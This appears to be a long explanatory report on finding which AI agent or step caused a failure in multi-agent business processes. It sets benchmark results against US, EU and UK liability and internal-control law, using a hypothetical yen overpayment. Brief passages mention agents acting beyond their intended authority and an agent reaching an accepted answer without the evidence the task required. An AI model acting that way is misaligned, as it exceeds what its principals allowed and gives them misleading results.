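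Newer models do better, at least on short runs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on Who&When logs, which average 9 steps in the shorter set and 29 in the longer one.

| Model | Short runs: agent | Short runs: step | Long runs: agent | Long runs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
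| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The percentages for long runs match a test of only 28 cases, in which Opus 5 would have correctly identified the agent in 23 and the step in 10. With 10 correct out of 28, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21 to 54 percent, so Opus 4.8's one-case lead over Opus 5 on steps doesn't show that it is better at identifying them.

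Zheng and colleagues also found that small models can contain information about the faulty step that does not appear in their answers. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was asked in three different ways and identified at most 7 percent of the faulty steps in long runs. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity identified 29 percent. The classifier needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals, which a company renting a model usually lacks.

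The 1,140 failed runs in LongRCA Bench average 156 steps, which is closer to the length of real office work. The most accurate method tested picks out suspicious steps, then checks whether the error was already in the handoff instruction each agent had received. It identified the correct step in 24.1 percent of runs, compared with 13.2 percent for the next best method. It named the correct role in 51.1 percent, but always naming the most common role for each type of task would have scored 40.3 percent. With stronger models, the same method identified the correct step more often in a sample of 200 runs, at 30.0 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5 percent with Kimi K3.

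*CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left single-agent runs out of its tests on Who&When Pro, a larger collection of mostly short runs with deliberately inserted errors, because models already solve nearly all of them. So the difficulty lies mainly in long records and in work that passes between agents, and a cross-department payment involves both.

### People disagree about the step too

These scores treat one human answer as correct, but careful readers often choose different steps. Three annotators labelled TraceElephant independently, and their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In LongRCA Bench, annotators all used the same written definition, but pairs of them agreed on the role in 66.1 percent of comparisons and on the exact step in only 40.3 percent. In 38.1 percent, their answers were more than 20 steps apart.

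The researchers settled disagreements through discussion or expert review, so each run has a single label, but the ambiguity remains. A model that scores 30 percent on these labels is therefore closer to human performance than it is to a perfect score. The human figures may matter more to a company. If two trained readers of the same log agree on the step less than half the time, one investigator's finding is weak evidence for a decision about someone's job or a department's budget. A second investigator who hasn't seen the first one's answer would at least reveal any disagreement.

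A model can also match the labels for the wrong reason. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined failures in which the agent took no harmful action but left something undone. Such a run has no faulty step to mark, so the labelling rule selects the point where the agent gave up, usually near the end. A program that always names the last step then scores well without reading anything. The acquisition memo also went wrong through an omission, and a model that picks late steps would blame the valuation agent or the person who signed the memo.

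Asking for several candidate steps may be more honest than asking for one. *RecordRoute* (2026) mentions a method that returns a region of the log, with calibrated confidence, instead of a single step. An investigator can read ten steps closely and would lose less time doing so than trusting one wrong answer.

### Re-running the failed process

Another way to test a diagnosis is to apply the correction and see whether the process then succeeds. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) did this in the simulated back office of an online shop, where agents issued refunds, handled product recalls and adjusted stock. It is the closest of these tests to finance. A model read the record of a failed run, chose one step and proposed a different action for it. The program restored the exact state before that step, carried out the new action and let the original agent continue. It repeated this five times.

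An agent may also succeed on a second attempt by luck. The researchers therefore repeated the procedure with the agent's original action, as a placebo, and subtracted:

causal repair = success rate with the correction − success rate with the original action.

In one refund case, several models proposed a better email to the customer at step 43. The agent then succeeded in 5 of 5 attempts, compared with 1 of 5 with its own email, for a score of +80 points. Another model changed the refund amount one step earlier. The agent had succeeded in 3 of 5 attempts with the original amount but failed every time with the new one, so this proposed correction scored −60 points.

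Grok 4.7 had the highest average over 62 failures, at 51.3 points. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.9, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 36.1 with its reasoning set below the maximum. But no difference between any two of the 13 models was statistically reliable, and there were 5 failures that no model repaired. The placebo was necessary because restarting at a random step without changing anything led to success 27.7 percent of the time.

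A repair that works may still leave the cause unknown. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either step can be repaired, and their score accepts both repairs. Testing one correction at a time, like the definition of a decisive error, also misses cases where either of two faults alone could cause the error. In the yen payment, correcting either record alone would score zero. An investigator who suspects such a case has to correct both faults together, then put each one back separately.

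The number of combinations grows quickly, from 16 for four faults to more than a million for 20. Causal Agent Replay, a method that Canale and Soulis cite, uses re-runs to calculate Shapley credit for interacting steps, but its validation used synthetic models.

A model can also choose a different step when asked about the same failure again. GPT-6 Luna chose the same step both times for 74 percent of the failures. A company that asks only once would not know which of its findings would change on a second attempt.

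### Why a failure may not happen again

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same input can lead to different actions. Providers update models, sometimes without changing the name. Company records change too, and by the time an investigation starts, someone has probably corrected the supplier's currency. Few accounting systems can be restored to an exact earlier state. Canale and Soulis avoided this problem by using a simulation that stores its entire state, and by checking that every earlier observation came out identical before they changed anything.

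Chen and colleagues watched each re-run for only three steps after the correction, because random variation in later steps would have obscured the correction's effect. They could therefore tell whether an agent behaved better immediately afterwards, but not whether the whole task would have succeeded.

Success on a re-run can be misleading too. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) found that restarting failed web tasks without any guidance repaired 6.9 percent of them, more than the methods that first gave the agents feedback on what had gone wrong. In one case, an investigator who looked only at the result would have recorded a repair, because the agent returned the accepted answer, 30 percent. But the agent acknowledged that it had relied on general historical patterns instead of the evidence the task required.

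Rare payment errors are hard to reproduce by re-running the agent. If the invoice agent drops the currency from 1 invoice in 1,000, five re-runs would reproduce the error in only about 1 in 200 investigations. A company would need roughly 3,000 re-runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent repeated in at least two of three new attempts, so their results provide little evidence about errors this rare.

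The company can still test parts of the yen payment exactly. The rule that fills in dollars is ordinary code, so the company can run it with the currency present, absent or in conflict with the supplier record. These runs establish the "S or I" part of the formula without a language model. The approval is the hardest step to re-run, because a person who has heard about a 4.8 million dollar mistake will look carefully the next time. Putting test errors in the normal approval queue gives better evidence of what an approver would have caught on an ordinary day.

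### What these tests leave out about finance

Apart from those in the simulated back office, the agents in these collections mostly plan trips, browse websites, answer research questions or repair software. Their logs usually begin when the task does. In the yen payment, the supplier-data agent may have entered the wrong currency in another department's system months before the invoice arrived. If the log starts with the invoice, no method can select that step, however good its model.

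The usual labels also name one step per failure. *CoEvo-RSI* kept only single-error runs in its attribution data, which simplifies scoring but excludes cases like the yen payment, with its four faults. The tests count each run as either a success or a failure, so a run would still fail if a correction reduced an overpayment from $4,768,000 to $40,000, even though a company would care a great deal about the difference.

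Some financial failures also have no agreed right answer. In the yen case, the correct amount was on the invoice. But in an acquisition, lawyers may disagree about whether a guarantee should reduce the price, and until they settle that, nobody can say whether leaving it out was an error. Even in TraceElephant, where the tasks have correct answers, GPT-4o found fewer faulty steps when it didn't have those answers.

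A company can fill some of these gaps with its own test. It could insert errors into a copy of its payment process, including old errors in the supplier file and pairs of errors that make each other look correct, then ask a model to find them in the logs. The company wouldn't need annotators to identify where the errors began, because it put them there. It would still have to decide in advance whether the model should name the incorrect record or the check that should have caught it.

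## What does the law require of the company and its officers?

A court cannot order an AI agent to repay a loss, because the agent is not a legal person and owns nothing. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports a law firm's analysis that American courts must attribute an autonomous transaction to a user, developer, operator or another legally recognised party. When a company's own agents make the error, that party is normally the company. The company may then have claims against its bank, supplier or software vendor. Its officers and directors have separate duties.

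In law, an "agent" is a person who acts on someone else's behalf, so software does not qualify. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when they malfunction unexpectedly. California has a similar, binding rule. Since January 2026, anyone sued there over harm from an AI system they developed, modified or used cannot argue in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

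### Attribution to the company

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that takes effect only in states that enact it. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has. Under Massachusetts's version, the General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, two companies' programs can form a contract even if no individual knew of it or reviewed the terms. The model law's drafters explain in their comments that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. They call such a program a tool, whose user is generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw programs that would learn from experience, and left courts to adapt the definition of these programs accordingly.

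The company in the yen example therefore could not escape its equipment order by showing that software had placed it. But the Act covers only transactions between two or more persons. Accounts payable and treasury belong to the same legal person, so the Act has no rule for an invoice that passes between them. The Act sometimes lets an individual undo a mistake made while dealing with another party's program, but a company whose own program erred has to rely on its contracts and the general law of mistake, unless the parties had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors.

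In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a British Columbia small-claims tribunal ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada's chatbot had told a grieving customer to buy tickets and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. The decision does not bind other courts, and it depended on the duty of care that a business owes its customer. Rivers did not need to consider which Air Canada department should have corrected the chatbot.

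A larger dispute reached Singapore's Court of Appeal after Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, changed some passwords and failed to update the program that collected prices from other exchanges. With little price data available, Quoine's platform began automatically closing two customers' positions at the best price on offer. That price came from another trader, B2C2, whose programmer had set a fallback of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the market supplied too little data. Thirteen trades went through at roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04, and Quoine cancelled them the next day. B2C2's fallback, like the rule that fills an empty currency field with dollars, kept the software running when information was missing.

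Menon (2020), in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, held for the majority that the trades were binding and that Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling them. A contract can fail if one party knew that the other was mistaken about its terms. Since no person had watched these trades, the majority asked what B2C2's programmer knew between writing the software and the trades, and whether he had meant to exploit such a mistake. It found that he had not. *Algorithmic Contracts* summarises a dissent by Jonathan Mance, who would have allowed a court to set the trades aside if the mistake would have been obvious to a reasonable person.

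The majority tied its reasoning to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. An agent built on a language model may not, and the person who wrote its instructions may have little idea what it will do, so it is unclear whose knowledge a court would examine. This uncertainty matters less for the yen payment because the contract with the supplier was sound and stated the right price. Only the payment was wrong, and a separate body of law governs mistaken payments.

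### The bank's share of the loss

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted, governs business wire transfers in the United States. Under Article 4A, a company that instructs its bank to make a transfer is the "sender," and the instruction is a "payment order."

The company could not shift the loss to the bank by arguing that its payment agent had exceeded its authority. Under the Uniform Commercial Code's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, an order that passes a commercially reasonable security procedure generally counts as the customer's "whether or not authorized", if the bank acted in good faith and followed the procedure. The reason, according to the official comments printed in the South Carolina Senate's *Journal of the Senate*, is that a bank cannot know who sent an electronic message, so it relies on the procedure and not on any particular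 person's authority.

A second part of the comments, in the South Carolina Senate's *Journal of the Senate* (1995), deals with mistakes. In one example, a sender means to wire 1,000 dollars but orders 1,000,000. The sender must normally pay its bank the full amount and try to recover the excess from the recipient. The loss moves to the bank only if three conditions hold:

- The bank and the customer had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors of this kind.
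- The customer followed it.
- The bank did not follow it, and would have detected the error if it had.

The bank then has to pursue the recipient, even if the customer was careless, because the bank had the last clear chance to prevent the loss. New York's version, *Erroneous Payment Orders* (New York State Senate, 2014), also requires the customer to use ordinary care to find the error and report it within a reasonable time, at most 90 days after the bank's notice. A customer that misses the deadline owes the bank whatever loss the delay caused. The bank and the customer can allocate the loss differently by contract.

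The company in the yen example probably could not shift the loss to the bank. The rule applies to an order for more than the sender intended, and the bank would argue that the payment agent and the approver both intended to send 4,800,000 dollars. The company could reply that it intended to pay its invoice. The official example involves a mistake in the order itself, so it does not settle whose intention counts when the mistake came from another department. An ordinary procedure might not have caught the error anyway. If the bank checks the amount against a code, the two would have matched, because treasury's software would have generated the code from the wrong amount. A telephone call before any payment far above a supplier's usual range would have been more likely to catch the error.

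The rule on cancellation suits the yen payment better. According to the New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025), a recipient's bank that has already accepted a payment may agree to cancel it if the amount exceeds what the recipient was entitled to receive. The purchase order and invoice would show this without proof of anyone's intention. However, the bank can refuse unless the transfer system's rules provide otherwise. The sender normally has to cover a bank's costs, including reasonable legal fees, even if the attempt fails. If the supplier's account is in Japan, Japanese law governs the dealings between the supplier and its bank.

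Article 4A also covers handoffs outside the company. If a third-party system changes an order on its way to the bank, the sender is bound by what the system transmitted. In an example from the comments, a clearing house changes a $100,000 order to $1,000,000, and the originating bank is bound by the larger amount. Any claim against the system's operator depends on contract or other law. A company that lets an outside platform transmit its agents' payments takes on the same risk.

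If an agent records the wrong account number, the recipient's bank may rely on that number even if the payment order names someone other than the account holder, as long as the bank does not know about the mismatch. The business can avoid paying for the error by proving that the account holder was not entitled to the money, unless its own bank had warned it beforehand that banks may pay by number alone. A clause in the account agreement can serve as that warning.

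### Reclaiming the money from the supplier

American courts would usually let the company recover an overpayment to a supplier, even if the company was careless. The discharge-for-value rule from the Revlon litigation would not protect the supplier unless the company owed it other debts.

The recipient may also have a defence if it relied on the payment in good faith, for instance by spending the money on something it would not otherwise have bought. The details vary by state. The Michigan Supreme Court permits recovery unless the recipient relied on the payment to its detriment, and it rejected a rule from an earlier restatement that lower courts had used to deny recovery. Good-faith reliance would be hard to prove in the yen case, because a supplier that billed 4.8 million yen and received the equivalent of 720 million would struggle to convince a judge that it had not noticed the overpayment.

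A contract between the parties does not necessarily prevent a company from recovering money it paid by mistake. Writing for the federal appeals court in Denver, Bacharach (2023) described how the supermarket chain Safeway forgot for twelve years to deduct construction costs from the rent on a Wyoming store. The landlord argued that the written lease ruled out restitution, the legal remedy for returning such payments, but the court reinstated the claim (Garmisa, 2023). Small recurring errors by AI agents, such as an invoice agent never applying a discount, may also go unnoticed for years.

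The supplier's finances may be a bigger obstacle to recovery than its legal defences. In the Tenth Circuit's *Ericsson v. Corefirst Bank & Trust* (2018), Ericsson had overpaid a supplier, Stutler. Before Ericsson discovered the error, Stutler's bank took the money from Stutler's account to reduce what Stutler owed it. Ericsson sued the bank and lost, because the law protects a creditor who accepts payment of a debt without notice of someone else's claim. The ruling is not binding precedent, but it shows why a company should compare payments with orders daily rather than at the end of the quarter, when its only remaining claim may be against an insolvent supplier.

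### Claims against the software vendor

If a vendor's model or platform contributed to the error, the contract largely determines how much the company can recover. Business software contracts commonly exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, cap the vendor's total liability at the previous year's fees, and make the customer responsible for checking the output. Under such a cap, a company that pays 200,000 dollars a year could recover at most about 4 percent of the yen overpayment. It would first have to prove that the vendor breached the contract, which is difficult when the company itself chose dollars as the default.

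Large customers can negotiate higher caps. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a proposal by researchers from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two smaller firms. Vendors would receive their fees only after verified delivery and would post collateral before an agent could handle a customer's funds. A third party could also insure the transaction for a premium. The researchers acknowledge that pricing the risk is the hard part. An insurer would need data on failure rates, which companies so far lack.

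### Internal controls and the officers' signatures

The U.S. Code (2011) requires companies whose securities trade in the United States to maintain internal accounting controls. These must give reasonable assurance, among other things, that transactions follow management's authorisation and that staff compare recorded assets with actual ones at reasonable intervals. The duty dates from 1977 and applies regardless of a company's size or location, according to *A Layperson’s Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)*, published by the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of listed companies. A private company has no equivalent federal duty, though its lenders may impose one by contract.

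Congress defined reasonable assurance as the level that would satisfy prudent officials managing their own affairs, so one wrong payment does not prove a violation. But the SEC can act on poor controls without showing that the published accounts were wrong. JD Supra's *Called to Account* describes an order that focused on transactions executed without proper authorisation. The yen payment could be judged authorised or unauthorised. A manager approved it, but management's general authorisation presumably covered only what the company owed.

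The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify in each quarterly and annual report that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material misstatement and the accounts fairly present the company's position. They must also certify that they are responsible for these controls, have evaluated them, and have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses. An officer who knowingly signs a false certification under the Act's criminal provision can face up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if the act was wilful.

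An agent's accidental error doesn't make a certification criminal. But a finance chief who doesn't know which agents can prepare payments is still in a weak position, because the certification covers an evaluation they could hardly have carried out. Officers can delegate the testing, but they must still sign the certification themselves.

The U.S. Code section *Management assessment of internal controls* requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year. At larger listed companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

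### Why a recovered overpayment still counts

A material weakness is a gap in controls that creates a reasonable possibility that the company will not prevent, or detect in time, a material misstatement in its accounts. The definition includes errors that could happen, so the size of the actual error is only a starting point for assessing the weakness.

Suppose the supplier calls the next morning and returns the money, and the auditors set the materiality threshold at 5 million dollars. The accounts end up correct, though the company recovered its money through the supplier's honesty rather than its own controls. The error was also below the threshold, but the same default would have turned an invoice for 20 million yen, worth about 133,000 dollars, into an overpayment of nearly 19.9 million dollars.

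The gap may still not be a material weakness if another check would reliably have caught the error before the company published its accounts. Checking the company's records against the bank statement would not be enough, since both would show 4,800,000 dollars. Comparing equipment spending with the budget might be enough if the reviewer investigates differences of that size. The SEC's definition in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Controls and procedures* (2003) also covers unauthorised uses of assets that could materially affect the accounts, so management would have to consider both the payment and how staff recorded it.

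If a material weakness exists at the end of the year, management cannot report that its controls are effective and must disclose the weakness. If the company replaces the default in March and shows by December that the new rule works, it can report that its controls are effective.

### The board's reliance on the acquisition memo

The acquisition memo is a matter of company law, which for most large American companies means Delaware law. If the buyer pays $780 million for a business worth $735 million, it probably can't recover the difference from the seller, because the seller disclosed the $45 million loan in the files. The shareholders may then ask whether the directors did their job.

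*Smith v. Van Gorkom*, decided by the Delaware Supreme Court in 1985, is the best-known case in which directors were held liable for approving a deal carelessly. Jerome Van Gorkom, who ran the railcar company Trans Union, negotiated its sale at 55 dollars a share. The board approved the sale at a two-hour meeting after a twenty-minute oral presentation, without a valuation study and without reading the merger agreement. The court held that the directors had been grossly negligent, even though 55 dollars was well above the market price. The case later settled for 23.5 million dollars.

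The directors had invoked section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute, which fully protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on information from officers, employees and board committees. It also protects reliance on anyone else the company selected with reasonable care, on matters the directors reasonably believe are within that person's expertise. The court accepted that an oral presentation could qualify as a report, but found that this one did not, because Van Gorkom had not read the agreement he was presenting and the finance chief's calculations were not meant to value the company.

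Delaware reacted in 1986 by allowing charter clauses like the one that later protected TIBCO's directors, and most large companies have adopted one.

### A memo written by agents

No Delaware court seems to have decided whether section 141(e) protects directors who rely on a memo that AI agents wrote. The best argument for protection is that the statute covers information an officer presents, whoever drafted it. Finance chiefs have long presented figures from junior analysts and spreadsheets. If the finance chief reviews and adopts the memo, directors are relying on the finance chief. The agents' findings in the company's files might also count as company records.

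The first argument against protection is that the statute's wording does not cover agents. An agent is neither an officer nor an employee, and it cannot be the "other person" with professional expertise because it is not a person. A finance chief who forwards the memo without opening the loan agreements also knows about as little of its basis as Van Gorkom knew of his merger agreement, so under *Van Gorkom* a court could refuse to treat the memo as an informed report. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the Delaware Supreme Court listed other ways for shareholders to overcome the protection, including proof that the directors did not in fact rely on the expert or were at fault for selecting the expert carelessly. Shareholders could raise the second objection against a board that never asked whether anyone had tested the agents.

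The first argument is stronger when a qualified person has checked the important figures and can answer questions about them. The omitted debt then resembles an ordinary analyst's mistake, and directors who asked sensible questions should be protected. Their protection is much less certain if the agents' output goes directly to the board. Directors can reduce the risk by asking who compared the debt figure with the full list of contracts and having the answer recorded in the minutes.

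The finance chief may be more exposed than the board. Section 141(e) mentions only directors, so officers have to rely on less certain protection from case law. Since 2022, Delaware companies have been able to shield senior officers from damages for carelessness, but not when the claim belongs to the company. A claim for overpaying in an acquisition normally belongs to the buying company, because it lost the money. Shareholders would still have to prove gross negligence, and missing a $45 million debt in a $780 million deal doesn't prove that on its own.

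### Regulators' positions in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have begun to address AI agents directly, but most of what they have published is guidance, and the binding rules cover limited groups.

| Instrument | Legal force | Who has to consider it |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary guidance | Any organisation that deploys agents |
| FINRA's oversight report for 2026 | Guidance on rules that already bind | US securities brokers |
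| UK senior managers regime | Binding | UK financial firms and their senior managers |
| EU AI Act, logging duties | Binding, for high-risk systems only | Companies that supply or use such systems |

Singapore's framework, which its digital regulator published in January 2026, fits the two invented cases most closely. It recommends limiting what each agent can do, dividing responsibility among named teams, and requiring human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also warns that people tend to trust automated output too readily. Companies are not legally required to follow the framework, but a claimant might cite it as evidence of what a careful company does.

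FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokers, warned in its December 2025 report about AI agents that act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority", as Lichtenberg notes. The report does not create new duties, but brokers must already apply FINRA's existing rule on supervision to their AI agents as well as their staff. FINRA has no authority over the manufacturer in the yen example.

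The British regime comes closest to a legal requirement that a named person answer for an automated process. Each senior manager at a bank or other regulated firm has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it would rely on existing rules rather than write new ones for AI. In January 2026, a parliamentary committee asked it to explain by the end of the year what the regime requires of managers whose firms use AI. The reasonable-steps standard is better for AI agents than strict liability or personal fault, because a manager can meet it by testing the approval queue even if an error later gets through.

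### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU AI Act has the most explicit logging rule. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and the companies that supply or use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act.

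An agent that pays suppliers or drafts acquisition memos is probably not high-risk. The annex lists uses such as recruitment, access to education and credit scoring of individuals, but not company payments or valuations. Some related uses could qualify. For example, an agent that decides whether a self-employed supplier is creditworthy may be scoring an individual. The annex also includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance, so a company should get legal advice before using a model to determine which employee caused a loss.

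For most payment agents, ordinary accounting law is therefore the more important source of record-keeping duties. According to the PCAOB's guide, listed companies must keep books and records that reflect their transactions accurately and in reasonable detail. An entry showing $4,800,000 for equipment that cost $32,000 would be inaccurate. But the rule does not require a company to store prompts, model versions or the history of its default settings, so a company could comply and still be unable to explain how the error happened.

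The law is much stricter about destroying evidence. Anyone who alters or deletes records, including an agent's log, to obstruct a federal investigation commits a crime punishable by up to twenty years in prison. A company that expects a lawsuit or an investigation must also suspend routine deletion of relevant records. Someone therefore needs the authority to stop automatic deletion in every department's system on the day the company discovers the error.

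## How should the company divide responsibility among its units?

Courts and regulators usually hold the company as a whole responsible, so the company has to decide which unit is responsible for an error that passed between units. Moving the loss from one unit's budget to another's doesn't reduce it, so a rule for dividing responsibility is useful only if it leads people to prevent future errors or is fairer than an improvised decision.

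Suppose the Japanese supplier has become insolvent and the 4,768,000 dollars is gone. The software team that owns the orchestration layer made the currency field optional some months earlier, because many domestic invoices don't print a currency. The same team set up the acquisition workflow so that the valuation agent receives only the summary of the contracts. Neither decision put a wrong figure in a record. Requiring the currency field again would not alone have stopped the yen payment, because the supplier record still listed dollars. But the team could have made the layer hold any payment whose records lacked a currency or listed different ones.

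### Five rules

| Who answers | Yen payment | Acquisition memo | Software team |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit where the error began | Shared services, whose wrong record is older | Legal department | Escapes, unless a risky setting counts as an error |
| The last approver | The manager who approved the payment | The executive who approved the purchase | Escapes |
| The owner of the failed check | Accounts payable or treasury, depending on who had to compare currencies | Whoever had to compare the summary with the findings, if anyone | Answers if the compulsory field was a check |
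| The unit with the cheapest prevention | Software team | Legal department or software team | Usually answers |
| One process owner | The owner of purchase to payment | The head of the acquisition process | Answers to the process owner |

The main argument for holding the unit where the error began responsible comes from COSO. If controls are weak where data enters, every later process inherits the problem, and correcting it becomes difficult and costly. This rule suits the memo, because the legal department's agent had found the debt and no other department knew about it. It suits the yen payment less well, because shared services and accounts payable each made a wrong record, and only the dates of those records distinguish the two departments. The company could hold both responsible, but treasury would still have no reason to check anything.

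The rule also needs to define "error", because a search for the earliest contributing decision can otherwise go on indefinitely. Investigators traced Knight Capital's loss to a change made seven years earlier. If the company counts only wrong or missing entries as errors, the search ends, but the software team is never responsible.

Holding the last approver accountable fits the RACI matrix, a table many companies already use to list, for each activity, who is responsible for the work, who is accountable, and whom to consult and inform. Cranefield and Oren explain that several people can share the work, but only one person, who has the authority to say yes or no, is accountable. The approver's name is also easy to find. The rule is reasonable for the memo, since an executive has days to decide and can ask a lawyer for a list of the target's loans. In the yen case, it turns a manager with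 seven seconds per payment into a moral crumple zone. The company could limit the rule to approvers who had the original documents and enough time to read them. Even then, the software team would not be held accountable, no matter how many approvers its settings misled.

The failed-check rule, which Chen and colleagues use to attribute failures, is fair to checkers because it blames them only for checks they were responsible for. But it rewards departments that refuse to take on checks, and if nobody was responsible for the missing comparison, nobody is accountable in either hypothetical case. The best remedy is to make the process owner accountable for every unassigned check. The rule can also apply to the software team, because a compulsory field is a check and the team switched it off.

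### The cheapest prevention

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the fourth rule for accidents. In *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish translation of a *Yale Law Journal* article, Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) argue that a court should ask who was in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. That party bears the loss and decides which precautions to buy, so the court need not work out which ones were worth taking.

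A rule based on carelessness can waste money. Suppose one party can prevent a 100 dollar accident for 5 dollars, and the victim can prevent it for 50. If the victim's carelessness cancels the first party's liability, the first party may do nothing and leave the victim to spend the 50 dollars.

In the yen case, if a check by treasury costs 20,000 dollars a year and a rule in the orchestration layer that holds doubtful payments costs 2,000, the software team is the cheaper choice. The gap is wider if the rule also prevents other kinds of error, because Calabresi and Hirschoff would spread its cost over all the accidents it avoids. For the memo, the cheapest prevention is probably a program that compares the agent's findings with its summary, which either the legal department or the software team could run.

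The unit that understands a risk may not be the one that can remove it. Treasury knows how often foreign invoices cause trouble, but only the software team can change the layer. Calabresi and Hirschoff acknowledge this problem and would compare the parties' advantages. A company can more easily require treasury to report the risk and the software team to respond.

*The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises a broader objection by Professor Rizzo, who argues that courts cannot reliably identify which party could have avoided a loss more cheaply, because technology changes and foreseeability is ambiguous. He prefers strict liability, under which a party pays whether or not it was careless, because it is more certain. Inside a company, hindsight makes it even harder to identify the right party. After the loss, one optional field looks like an obvious danger, but the software team may have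 had hundreds of optional fields.

The company can answer much of this objection by choosing in advance which unit is responsible for each type of error. It might assign currency errors to the software team and omitted debts to the legal department, then review these assignments every year. *Delegation Rights* (2026) takes a similar approach for agents that act for customers on other companies' platforms. It places responsibility on the party best able to prevent, monitor or control a risk, and lists the failures each party should answer for. For example, the agent's provider answers for missing logs, and the account holder answers for knowingly overriding a required warning.

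### One process owner

Under the fifth rule, the owner of the purchase-to-payment process answers for the yen payment even if no single department broke a rule. The advantage is that someone can start to explain and repair the damage before anyone settles which fault mattered most. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) argues that declaring one person responsible can solve a free-rider problem under some conditions.

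The rule is unfair if the process owner cannot control the departments involved. Here, the software team might report to the technology chief and change the currency field without telling anyone in finance. The process owner therefore needs the power to block such changes.

Giving someone the title of process owner may do nothing by itself. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes an experiment that moved the label "accountable" from one AI agent in a team to another. When the agents voted or debated, the label had no effect because those procedures never used it. When the accountable agent wrote the final answer, moving the label did affect the results, because a different model then did the writing. The experiment is therefore only an analogy for human managers. Still, a process owner who sees neither the payments nor the changes to the software is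 in much the same position as an agent with an unused label.

The five rules conflict less if the company divides the duties among its units. The process owner can explain what happened and organise the repair, while the unit that can prevent the error most cheaply has to install the safeguard. In the yen case, the owner of purchase to payment would explain the loss to the finance chief, and the software team would make the layer hold doubtful payments. The company should decide separately who bears the loss, and dividing it among the units has its own drawback.

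### Why treasury won't buy a worthwhile check

Suppose treasury can run a check that costs 20,000 dollars a year and prevents 50,000 in losses. The company would gain 30,000. But if treasury, shared services, accounts payable and the software team share losses equally, treasury saves only a quarter of the 50,000, or 12,500. Paying for the check would leave treasury 7,500 dollars worse off, so it doesn't run the check.

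Treasury would buy the check only if it bore more than 20,000 / 50,000 = 40 percent of losses. Sharing losses according to each unit's causal contribution doesn't reliably give Treasury enough reason to buy it. Treasury's share, calculated as a Shapley value, is about 42 percent, which is just enough. But if the investigator also counts the default to dollars as a cause, Treasury's share falls to 30 percent and it wouldn't buy the check.

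The economist Bengt Holmström proved that the problem is general. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, considered people who produce something together and divide the proceeds. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof in detail. A member has the right incentive only if an extra dollar for the team brings that member a full dollar. If sᵢ is the part of an extra dollar that goes to member i, and the team has n members, the two requirements are

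sᵢ = 1 for every member, and s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ = 1.

Both can hold only if n = 1. With four units, the shares would have to add up to 4.

Border points out that this short argument covers only smooth sharing rules, and gives a longer proof for other rules. If results fall short and nobody can see who caused the shortfall, the rule has to cut each member's pay by enough to deter that member. The cuts add up to more than the shortfall, which is impossible if the members always divide exactly what they produced.

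The same problem affects any formula whose shares add up to 100 percent. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026), for instance, divides responsibility according to how much of a decision each party passes on. If a person delegates 80 percent of a decision to one agent, which passes half of that to another, the person keeps 20 percent of the responsibility and each agent has 40 percent. These shares may help an auditor decide where to look first, but each party still has too little reason to prevent a loss it shares with the others.

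### Charging every unit the full loss

Holmström's remedy is to have someone outside the team charge its members shares that do not add up to the loss. In the example, head office would charge each of the four units the full 50,000 dollars. Treasury would then buy the check, because spending 20,000 dollars would save it 50,000. If it didn't, head office would record 200,000 dollars of charges for a loss of 50,000, with the extra 150,000 existing only in the internal budgets.

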